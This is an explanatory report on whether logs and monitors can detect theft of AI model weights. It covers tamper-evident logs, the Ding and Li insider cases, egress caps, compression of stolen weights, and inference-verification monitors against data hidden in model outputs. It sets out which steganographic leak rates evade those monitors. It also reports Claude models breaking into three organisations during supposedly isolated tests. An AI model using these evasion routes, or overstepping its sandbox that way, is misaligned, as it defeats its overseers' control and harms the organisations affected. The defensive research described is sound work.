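Adding more witnesses doesn't automatically make a log safer. If a root needs signatures from only three of ten witnesses, the server could show one tree to three of them and a different tree to three others. Valsorda proposes giving anyone who monitors the log's contents a root signed by at least eight of the ten. Since three plus eight is more than ten, those eight must include at least one witness who signed the root that another reader saw.

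A server could also hide new records by giving readers an old root that the witnesses had signed. The signatures carry timestamps, so readers can reject a root that is too old.

A witness receives only hashes and the size of the tree, so an AI developer could use one without sending it any records. But a consistency proof may contain the hash of a single record, and outsiders can sometimes guess what was hashed. Valsorda warns that someone could hash a long list of email addresses and look for matches. Account names and file names are similarly predictable. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents such guessing.

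Witnesses do not check whether the records are true, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses. Someone with access to the records still has to read them. Crosby and Wallach imagine an independent accounting firm doing this for a company's private log.

Public witness services are still at an early stage. Transparency.dev reports that custodians run 15 small devices called ArmoredWitness, but that the network depends on the reputation of one team, Google's TrustFabric. Another page on the site lists Google's test witnesses and describes Google's production witness as still in preparation. Until more organisations run witnesses, a developer could ask its auditor, its cloud provider and a major customer to sign its roots, provided they are independent enough not to help it cover up a theft.

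### Write-once storage and secure hardware

An administrator can still erase the whole log. The auditor will know that records are missing but not what was in them. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, which takes a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They cite Clifford Stoll, whose 1989 book about tracking a hacker describes how he attached a printer to a computer for this purpose. Many cloud providers now offer a software equivalent that blocks deletion of a file before a set date.

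A Merkle tree suits write-once storage because the hash of a completed branch never changes. The storage preserves the records, and the tree lets an auditor check that they are the originals. Crosby and Wallach caution that commercial write-once appliances are secure only if they work correctly, so the buyer should keep the root hashes elsewhere.

Another option is to send each record immediately to a machine with a different administrator. Schneier and Kelsey say that their scheme is unnecessary when there is a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, which data centres usually have. An AI developer would therefore need the self-destroying keys mainly for laptops that work offline and for the moments before a record leaves its server.

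Secure hardware can also help when the operator is not trusted. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying", because the organisation that writes them also controls the system that could change them. It proposes a certificate for each answer an AI model gives on a customer's device. The certificate contains a timestamp and hashes of the question, the answer and the model weights. A security chip signs it with a key that never leaves the chip, and each certificate links to the previous one. But the chip signs whatever hashes the software gives it, so a verifier also needs evidence that the right software was running.

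*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) protects more of the process. It runs the model's training software inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The system hashes every dataset and model that goes in or comes out, signs a record of what happened in between, and adds it to a Merkle-tree log. In preliminary tests fine-tuning two fairly small language models, the system increased the computing needed for training by less than 8%. An extra 8% on a run that cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would be about $6 million, although small tests are a poor guide to runs of that size.

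Atlas, a design by Spoczynski and colleagues, assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and excludes physical attacks on the chips. They also report that hardware support for verifying graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI accelerators is incomplete. This is a serious gap for developers of large models, who do most of their training on such chips. Atlas concentrates on changes to a model, and copying the weights changes nothing, so a developer would still need a log of file reads.

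### Where tamper evidence stops

In the email that Travis H. quotes, Kelsey warns that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". An intruder who controls the machine can make it record anything. Schneier and Kelsey describe an intruder who stages a fake attack in the log hours after the real one. An investigator might then trust all the records from before the fake attack, including false ones.

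Testing a log for alteration cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. If an administrator switches off logging on the storage server at 02:10, copies a checkpoint and switches logging back on at 02:40, the log will contain no record of the copy and will still pass every test for alteration. Logs on other machines offer the best chance of detecting the copy. The key service may have recorded a request for the decryption key at 02:14, and the network equipment may have recorded a large transfer. If each logger also sent a regular signal to a separate machine that recorded it, the half-hour gap would be visible there.

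A similar gap lasts from an event until the next root leaves the company. If the server sends roots once an hour, an administrator may have up to an hour to edit a record without causing a mismatch. In Valsorda's example, getting the witnesses' signatures takes less than a second, so a developer can make the gap very short.

A root hash can't restore a deleted record either, because 32 bytes can't hold the text of a billion records. The full records therefore need a backup, which the root hash can authenticate. If someone finds an old copy of record 2 and its hash is b81c, the auditor can use the original root to confirm that the copy is genuine. Compact designs also need a backup of the full records. One such design, in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025), represents each event in a workflow such as a clinical trial as a fixed number of short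 fields, many of them hashes.

A failed check doesn't show what caused the mismatch, which could be a faulty disk or a dishonest administrator. It may not show which record changed either. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier logger that calculates one tag for a whole batch, so an auditor learns only that something in the batch has changed. Another logger tags every record, which identifies the changed one but adds 5% to storage and 40% to running time. Nitro saves a tag periodically, which narrows the search to the records between two tags.

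## Can access records catch an insider?

A tamper-evident log can preserve every entry and still not expose a theft, because an employee who steals files usually has permission to open them. The records look like normal work until someone has a reason to examine them closely. Google took about 19 months to discover most of what its engineer Linwei Ding had copied. xAI says it caught its engineer Xuechen Li in 17 days, but he had already left by then.

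### How an investigator works from records

Suppose an investigator finds a record of research-0417 copying a checkpoint to workstation ws-212. The first job is to preserve the evidence. Many systems delete old log entries on a schedule, so the investigator switches off the deletion and exports the remaining entries. Starting the workstation and opening a few folders could overwrite deleted files and change the dates on others, so the investigator makes a forensic image, an exact copy of everything on the disk, which may include recoverable parts of deleted files. The investigator hashes the image immediately and works only on copies.

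The investigator then puts the entries from all the logs into one timeline, converting the times to UTC and correcting for any clock known to be wrong. Entries from just before the copy show how the account logged in, and those from just after it may show the workstation connecting to a USB drive or a personal cloud account. The timeline should also include dates from outside the logs, such as those of a job offer, a resignation or a flight. A copy made three days before a resignation deserves more attention than the same copy made in the middle of a project.

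Connecting the account to a person is harder. The investigator compares its logins with network addresses, two-factor codes, door badges and camera footage. If the account research-0417 logged in from abroad while its owner's badge opened a door in California, someone may have stolen the password or borrowed the badge. Any one of these records can be misleading, so the investigator looks for several that agree and would be hard to fake together.

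If the account copied a checkpoint, the hash and byte count may be enough to identify it. Documents take longer because someone has to open them, find the originals and decide which were secret.

The investigator also has to look for other copies by searching the company's storage for the same hash and checking every transfer out of ws-212. A hash search will miss a copy converted to another format. The company can't search an employee's home computer or private cloud account without the employee's consent or a court's help.

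### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, a job that gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about its chips and computer clusters. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google was already recording employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also kept badge times, network addresses and two-factor logins in a database that software and analysts checked regularly.

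On 21 May 2022, Ding began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied material from internal documents into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. According to The Wire China's trial coverage, he had uploaded 129 files by the end of the first day and nearly 600 by July. The indictment dates the last upload to 2 May 2023, while the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, puts the thefts between May 2022 and April 2023.

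Meanwhile, Ding was preparing to leave. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing clusters of AI chips, and on 24 November he presented it to investors in Beijing. He did not tell Google about either company.

The first alert came from a different set of 66 files, which Ding uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. The Wire China reports that some contained information about Google employees, so the security team worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. On 8 December, a Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding said he had no other job and had uploaded the files as evidence of his work. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted all copies of any non-public Google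 information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

By 8 December, Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Google found the uploads three weeks later by searching the history of his network activity, so the entries must already have existed on 8 December. A search under his name then would probably have expanded the inquiry from 66 files to more than a thousand.

Google's records also conflicted about where Ding was. The door log placed him at his office in California on 4, 6 and 8 December, because an intern was scanning his badge for him, while his laptop was in China. Google had an automatic alert for this kind of mismatch, the "Impossible Location Signal", but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag this one. The intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another after Google began requiring them to come to the office. If so,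 the door log did not reliably show where employees were, and an alert based on it might often have had a harmless cause.

According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He did this after signing the affidavit saying he no longer had them. Google's logs may not show the download, because it need not have touched Google's network.

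Around 29 December, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation, and within about an hour it had suspended his network access. Google searched his history only after that, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched footage from the building's entrance, which showed the intern using his badge.

Google was slower to secure the laptop. Ding came to the campus the next morning on a guest badge, deleted thousands of the exported PDFs and emptied the trash. Google locked the machine about half an hour later. The laptop's activity log recorded the deletion, however, and his personal cloud account still held copies.

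Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home the next day, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and obtained a separate warrant for his cloud accounts on 13 January. One account contained more than 1,000 files of confidential Google information. The files were much stronger evidence than the upload log alone, because prosecutors could show what was in them.

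The reported size of the theft varies because the counts cover different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) reported more than 500 confidential files, and the superseding indictment raised the count to more than 1,000. The Wire China reports more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots. Prosecutors treated only 105 of the documents, or 2,425 pages, as trade secrets. The upload log could supply the larger totals, but someone had to read the documents to identify the trade secrets.

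### From 14 convictions to seven

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The theft convictions have been upheld so far. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding a new trial and found "overwhelming evidence" that he uploaded the files intending to benefit himself and his company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

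The espionage convictions required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted him on all seven of those counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria thought the evidence merely suggested that by September to December 2023 Ding intended to make money from the Chinese government. The charged uploads had ended months earlier. Precise upload dates helped prove the theft but made it harder to use Ding's later plans as evidence of what he had intended at the time.

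On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives his fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

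### Xuechen Li at xAI

No trial has tested the accusations against Li, which come mainly from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August. Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train its model, Grok. His work gave him access to components across all of the company's technology.

xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled on 25 July 2025. The same day, he received $2.2 million from selling company shares, which brought his total sales to about $7 million. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI due to start on 19 August. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a statement that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

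xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent exfiltration. By its account, Li had deleted his browser history and system logs, renamed the files and compressed them before uploading them. The security software's logs nevertheless survived, perhaps because the software had sent them to a server that he didn't control.

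xAI emailed Li a demand for the data on the day of the discovery. According to the complaint, he met the company's lawyers on 14 and 15 August, with his own lawyer present, and admitted both taking the files and covering his tracks. He also gave them a handwritten statement to that effect. On 18 August he signed an agreement that allowed experts to make forensic images of his devices and accounts.

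The agreement was supposed to include all of Li's passwords. xAI alleges that the password for the most important account was missing, and that Li had changed it on 11 August after receiving the demand. His lawyer replied that Li didn't remember the new password. Experts who examined Li's devices also found accounts he had not disclosed, including some to which he had uploaded xAI material.

If this account is accurate, xAI could show that files had gone to a particular account but couldn't open the account to see what it held or whether Li had copied the files again. The demand letter also gave him a chance to lock the company out. Ding had a similar opportunity the morning after Google suspended his access. An employer can lock its own laptops before confronting a suspect, but it may need a court order to secure a private account.

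In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order barring Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of any trade secrets in his possession, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*, which lists the next hearing for 7 October. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer had accepted that some order would follow but worried that complying with parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, since he also faced a criminal investigation.

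The court issued the restraining order without deciding whether Li had stolen anything, and no ruling on that question appears to have followed. Judge Lin dismissed xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

### Why one discovery took 19 months and the other 17 days

| | Ding at Google | Li at xAI, as alleged |
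|---|---|---|
| First known copying | 21 May 2022 | 25 July 2025 |
| Resignation | 26 December 2023 | 28 July 2025 |
| Discovery of that copying | About 29 December 2023 | 11 August 2025 |
| Delay | About 587 days | 17 days |
| What led to the discovery | Outside tip | Routine log review |

The comparison makes Google look worse than it was in one respect. Its security team questioned Ding six days after his December upload, faster than xAI's 17 days. Without the tip, Google might have counted the case as a quick detection of 66 files. xAI's figure may also be too short, because it starts from the earliest copying the company knows about.

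The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. Google deserves that credit for the December files but not for the trade secrets. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats was "horrific". This is harsh on a security team dealing with an enormous volume of records, but closing the case without finding the earlier uploads is hard to defend.

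At the trial, Google's witnesses said that one monitoring system captured about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and that software tracking uploads and downloads recorded 6 million events a day. At one second per event, one person would need more than two months to read a day's transfers. Software therefore has to filter the events before a person reviews them, and Google's did not flag Ding's earlier uploads. xAI's routine review had the advantage of starting with logs from software dedicated to detecting exfiltration.

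Ding's copying method also removed the clues that Google's software relied on. Matt Linton of the security team testified that a program called WebProtect looked for contextual details, such as identifiers of a document's authors or the internal folder it came from. Pasting the text into Apple Notes stripped these out. A search by hash would also have missed the PDFs and any files that Li compressed, though not files he had only renamed.

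Software can monitor behaviour instead. Taking notes, exporting a PDF and uploading a file are all ordinary actions, but doing all three for 129 files in one day is unusual. A rule based on that sequence would work even if the software couldn't recognise the text. It would work less well against a patient thief. Ding uploaded in batches, but 1,000 files spread evenly over the same period would have averaged only about three a day.

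His legitimate access made him harder to detect. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports his lawyers' argument that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's system of confidentiality labels was incoherent. The jury rejected their claim that the documents were not trade secrets, but broad access and unreliable labels also make detection harder. If only 20 people may open a document, a read by anyone else is an immediate warning, but with 160,000 permitted readers almost every read is allowed.

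Some detection systems compare employees with their own past behaviour. This might not have helped much either, because Ding had kept extensive notes about his work since his first day at Google. Copying internal material into Apple Notes was normal for him, though the uploads were new.

A company can use old records without reading all of them by checking an employee's transfers when they resign. If xAI had reviewed Li's recent transfers when he resigned on 28 July, it could have found the alleged copying three days after it happened and four days before he left. The same check on Ding, if limited to the previous 90 days, would have found his December upload but missed the earlier ones, which had ended almost eight months before he resigned. If Google had kept its transfer logs for only a year, it would by then have lost the records of the nearly 600 files he uploaded between May and July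 2022.

### What a false-alarm rate means

The two error rates that matter here are the share of thefts a detection system misses and the share of innocent events it flags. The public accounts of these two cases include neither rate for Google's or xAI's software.

At Google's volume of 6 million transfer events a day, a detector would need a very low false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged one innocent transfer in 10,000, it would raise about 600 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 100 hours, a full day's work for 12 or 13 people.

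If this imaginary detector had been running on the day Ding uploaded his first 129 files and had caught every one, it would have raised about 729 alarms at the same daily volume, of which 18% were real. On a day without a theft, every alarm would be false. Even a detector that caught every stolen file would therefore leave the security team spending most of its time on innocent employees.

Grouping the alarms by person would turn Ding's 129 uploads into one case with 129 pieces of evidence, which is easier to notice and quicker to investigate than 129 separate alerts. But a false-alarm rate for people isn't comparable to one for transfers. A rate of one in 1,000 produces 6,000 false alarms a day if the system checks 6 million transfers, but 160 if it checks each of 160,000 people once a day. A company comparing detection products therefore needs to know what each one counts as an event, as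 well as its error rate.

Setting a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets a careful thief take more without being flagged. A company can partly avoid this trade-off, for example by investigating even small transfers by employees who have just resigned or have access to unreleased models, and requiring stronger evidence for everyone else. This would have made Li an obvious candidate for review on 28 July 2025. It would have done little to flag Ding in May 2022, when he was still more than a year and a half from resigning and Google didn't know he was looking for another job.

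## Can records show whether the weights themselves left?

Ding's uploads were small enough to pass for ordinary office traffic. The weights of a large model are harder to disguise because a thief has to move terabytes, which takes time. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second, which is less than a typical video call uses.

| Connection speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time if compressed to a sixteenth |
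|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

### Egress limits and egress records

Because the weights are a large file, a developer can slow their theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic introduced such a cap in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These comprised more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls included two-person approval for access to the weights and "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". In a report on these measures, Anthropic expected that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

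A bandwidth cap only delays a thief, so someone has to notice the transfer before it finishes. If the cap is 100 megabits a second, a team that reviews its egress log once a week will probably discover the theft after the transfer is complete. At 1 megabit a second, the same team can review the log 13 times before the transfer ends.

A transfer at 1 megabit a second moves 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is easy to miss in a data centre that sends its customers hundreds of gigabytes. The team therefore needs running totals over weeks or months, as well as daily ones. It also needs a total for the whole group of protected computers, because a thief can split the transfer among many destinations. The team should count traffic on separate network equipment, because an intruder who controls a server can make it under-report its own traffic.

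A running total can also rule out a theft. If only 10 gigabytes have left a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue for compressing a model's answers before they leave. Text compresses better than weights do, so the developer could set a lower cap on outgoing data without cutting off customers. It could also restrict its most capable models to sending very short answers to a less capable model, which would write the full text for the customer.

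### How compression shortens a theft

Developers already compress weights to run models more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work right away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the file could be if the model could be repaired later.

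Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to an average of 1.15. They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits per weight, the score fell to 48.4%. Random guessing would score about 25%.

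Brown and colleagues conclude that thieves could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100. The evidence for the upper end is weak because, for the 70-billion-weight model it comes from, they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals but did not fully test the resulting model. When they compressed a 7-billion-weight model to 1.52 bits per weight, with much less retraining, its MMLU score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%. Still, a developer setting an egress cap should plan for the compressed size. Compressing a terabyte of weights by a factor of 16 cuts the time a defender has to detect a transfer at 1 megabit a second from three months to less than six days.

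The defender can try to make the weights harder to compress, but Brown and colleagues achieved only a 3% to 10% improvement when they retrained a model for this purpose.

### Keys and second approvals

If the stored weights are encrypted, a log of key releases shows where and when a readable copy could have existed. For example, if the key service sent the key for an unreleased model to six machines in October, an investigator can start with those machines and their network traffic instead of searching the whole company.

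If a second person must approve each request, a thief with one stolen account can't get the key just by asking for it. The approval record should name both people and include the file's hash, the destination and the reason. An approver who sees only "access request" can't tell a routine restart from a copy to a laptop. Approvers also have to take the control seriously. Google employees scanned badges for one another as a favour, and colleagues could approve one another's requests just as casually.

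Both records stop at the moment of decryption, and serving machines may fetch the key automatically whenever they restart, with no person involved.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that backups create another problem. A thief may be able to copy an encrypted backup from a less protected site, and then needs to get only the key out of the main data centre. A typical key has 256 bits, which take about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 megabit a second, so an egress total would never reveal the transfer.

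The backup site needs its own records of reads and outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend protecting the encryption keys with dedicated hardware and logging every restoration of a backup. Changing the key after a theft doesn't protect the stolen backup, because the old key still decrypts it.

### Data hidden in a model's answers

A developer can disconnect an unreleased model from the internet, but a public model has to answer its customers. An intruder who controls the serving machine could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, which would still read normally. This is called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimate how long such a theft would take:

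T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

The number of days needed to steal a model through its outputs is the model's size after any compression, divided by the amount of hidden data the thief's accounts receive each day. One estimate is for a model of 1.8 trillion weights and a thief with 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the output able to carry hidden data. The theft would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with the model compressed to a thirty-second of its size. If each account also received one image a day, it would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

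They also assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. The thief would then have about a 0.2% chance of going undetected for 6,000 days, but an 83% chance of going undetected for 188. These estimates are rough because they assume more compression than the level at which the small test model lost eight points on MMLU, and a daily chance of detection that stays the same however much data the thief sends.

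Inference verification is designed to detect this kind of theft. The server that passes messages between customers and the model logs every request and answer, along with the versions of the model and code and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the logged answers with a trusted copy of the model. If the serving machine has changed its answers to carry hidden data, some of their tokens should differ from the recomputed ones.

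Recomputing an answer takes less hardware time than generating it. A model normally generates one token at a time, but the verification server can process the whole logged text in one pass and work out which token should have come next at each position. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for short texts, generation uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than this. Because the server predicts each token from the logged text before it, one mismatch doesn't affect all the later comparisons.

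### Why an innocent answer may not match

To choose the next token, many systems give each candidate a score from the model and add a random number determined by the seed:

Y* = the token i with the highest value of (lᵢ / T + gᵢ)

Here lᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number for that token, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The same scores and seed always give the same token, Y*. In practice the scores differ slightly between runs, because computers round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. The invented example below shows three candidates for the next word after "The cat sat", with T = 1.

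| Next word | Serving machine | Verification server |
|---|---|---|
| on | 3.10 + 0.42 = 3.52 | 3.10 + 0.42 = 3.52 |
| beside | 1.80 + 1.71 = 3.51 | 1.82 + 1.71 = 3.53 |
| under | 1.20 + 0.30 = 1.50 | 1.20 + 0.30 = 1.50 |

The serving machine outputs "on", but the verification server predicts "beside". This mismatch is innocent, because a rounding difference of 0.02 in one score is enough to reverse a near-tie. Rounding could not plausibly explain a logged answer containing "under".

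Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an uncompromised machine would be to produce each logged token with the recorded seed. A token is "safe" if this likelihood is above a threshold. A token below the threshold is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top-scoring candidates before the random numbers are added, and "dangerous" if it is not.

They calculated the most data that any attacker could hide while choosing only tokens that the verifier would accept, rather than testing a particular attack. If the verifier accepts only one token at a position, the choice can carry no information. A choice between two accepted tokens can carry one bit, and a choice among n can carry log₂ n bits. Adding these amounts over all positions gives an upper limit on the hidden data.

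The calculation covered four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. If a data centre sends out a terabyte of answers a day and an intruder controls all of them, stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 200 days under this limit, instead of one.

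The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (one in 10,000) in the introduction. In a 500-token answer, the higher rate would produce five false flags on average, while the lower rate would average one false flag in every 20 such answers. The paper's graphs measure false positives in percent, so the lower rate is probably intended.

The 200-day figure is also based on uncompressed weights. If an attacker can compress them by a factor of 16, it falls to about 12 days. On the other hand, reaching the limit would require the attacker to use every acceptable choice perfectly, which would be difficult.

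Checking a random sample of answers can be enough. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, but the verifier still has to recognise it.

### From single tokens to an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how many flagged tokens should raise an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows why that number is difficult to set. A patient attacker may leave only weak evidence in each answer, but a monitor that checks millions of normal answers for weak evidence will eventually raise a false alarm.

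Their monitor keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch where the expected token scored higher by more than a set margin, and 0 if it doesn't. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in normal answers, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor must set λ before it examines the answer.

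Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5, the highest value allowed for that q. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. In normal traffic, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If mismatches become more frequent, the average multiplier rises above 1 and the score tends to grow.

The monitor calculates seven of these scores, each with a different margin, and raises an alarm if their average reaches 200. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of this ever happening in normal traffic to at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Another 0.5% allows for error in estimating q, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as in the trusted traffic used to estimate q.

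Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models with two kinds of simulated attacker. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could limit the changes to near-ties, where mismatches also occur without an attack. The table shows how often the monitor caught this attacker within 250 answers at three rates of hidden data.

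| Model | Slowest | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The two models on which the monitor did badly also produce more innocent mismatches, in about 1.7% of tokens compared with about 0.5% for the other two. The two with more mismatches are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

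The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams of normal traffic for each model. The streams reused the same 250 answers in different combinations, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would provide.

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the earlier classifier by raising an alarm at the first token it labeled "dangerous". This flagged at least 98% of normal streams and never caught the attacker who didn't know the seed. The result counts less against the classifier because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed that alarm rule. Even with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 tokens, the roughly 70,000 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's normal test answers would produce about seven false flags.

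The leak rates that went undetected are too slow to steal a large model quickly. At 0.030 bits per token, a terabyte of weights would take more than 260 trillion tokens to leak, or about 16 trillion if the thief compressed it by a factor of 16. But a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers of the length tested. Keys therefore should not be stored on the serving machine in a form its software can read.

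More detailed logging could reduce the remaining leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token after recomputation and attributes it to the verifier's tolerance for rounding differences. If the log also records which requests the machine processed together, the exact software versions and how the work was divided among chips, the verifier can repeat the calculation on identical hardware. The results can then match exactly, so the verifier no longer needs that tolerance.

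### What inference verification takes on trust

The verification server must be uncompromised, and it holds another copy of the weights that needs protection. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that it send out little more than its verdicts, so that its egress cap can be much tighter than those on the serving machines. They also suggest having separate teams run several verification servers.

The log must contain the answers that customers received. If an intruder could send one answer and log another, the recomputation would match the log and reveal nothing. A Merkle tree would protect the records from later changes, but the developer also needs to prevent the serving machine from writing false records and ensure that every outgoing message corresponds to a logged request.

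The method assumes that the intruder cannot choose the seed or predict which answers the verifier will check, and that no data leaves by other means, such as tiny delays between messages. Rinberg and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. They expect that the method can be adapted, but some versions would give an intruder more choices that would pass the check.

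### What is "no sign of access" worth?

After an intrusion, companies often announce that they have found no sign that anyone accessed the weights. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the records were to show a theft. Suppose investigators initially see a 10% chance that the intruder took the weights. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the records would reveal nine in ten thefts, but only to about 8% if they would reveal one in five.

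An organisation can easily miss an intrusion. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing records of 141,006 test sessions, the earliest of them from April. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Before that, both could truthfully have said they had found no evidence of a breach.

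**Claude Mythos, April 2026.** On 21 April, Bloomberg News reported that a small group from a private online forum was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected companies. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location partly from information leaked in the Mercor breach. The group still had access when Bloomberg published.

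According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group copied the weights, and it did not need them to use the model. But logs of this kind of access may look ordinary and reveal little. The group had a contractor's access and, according to Tom's Hardware, stuck to simple tasks such as building websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. To support its statement, Anthropic would need the contractor's logs as well as its own. An inventory showing that the contractor never held a copy of the weights would be better evidence than the absence of an alarm.

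On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. In October, the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no sign of him "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" its model weights, source code or customer data (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

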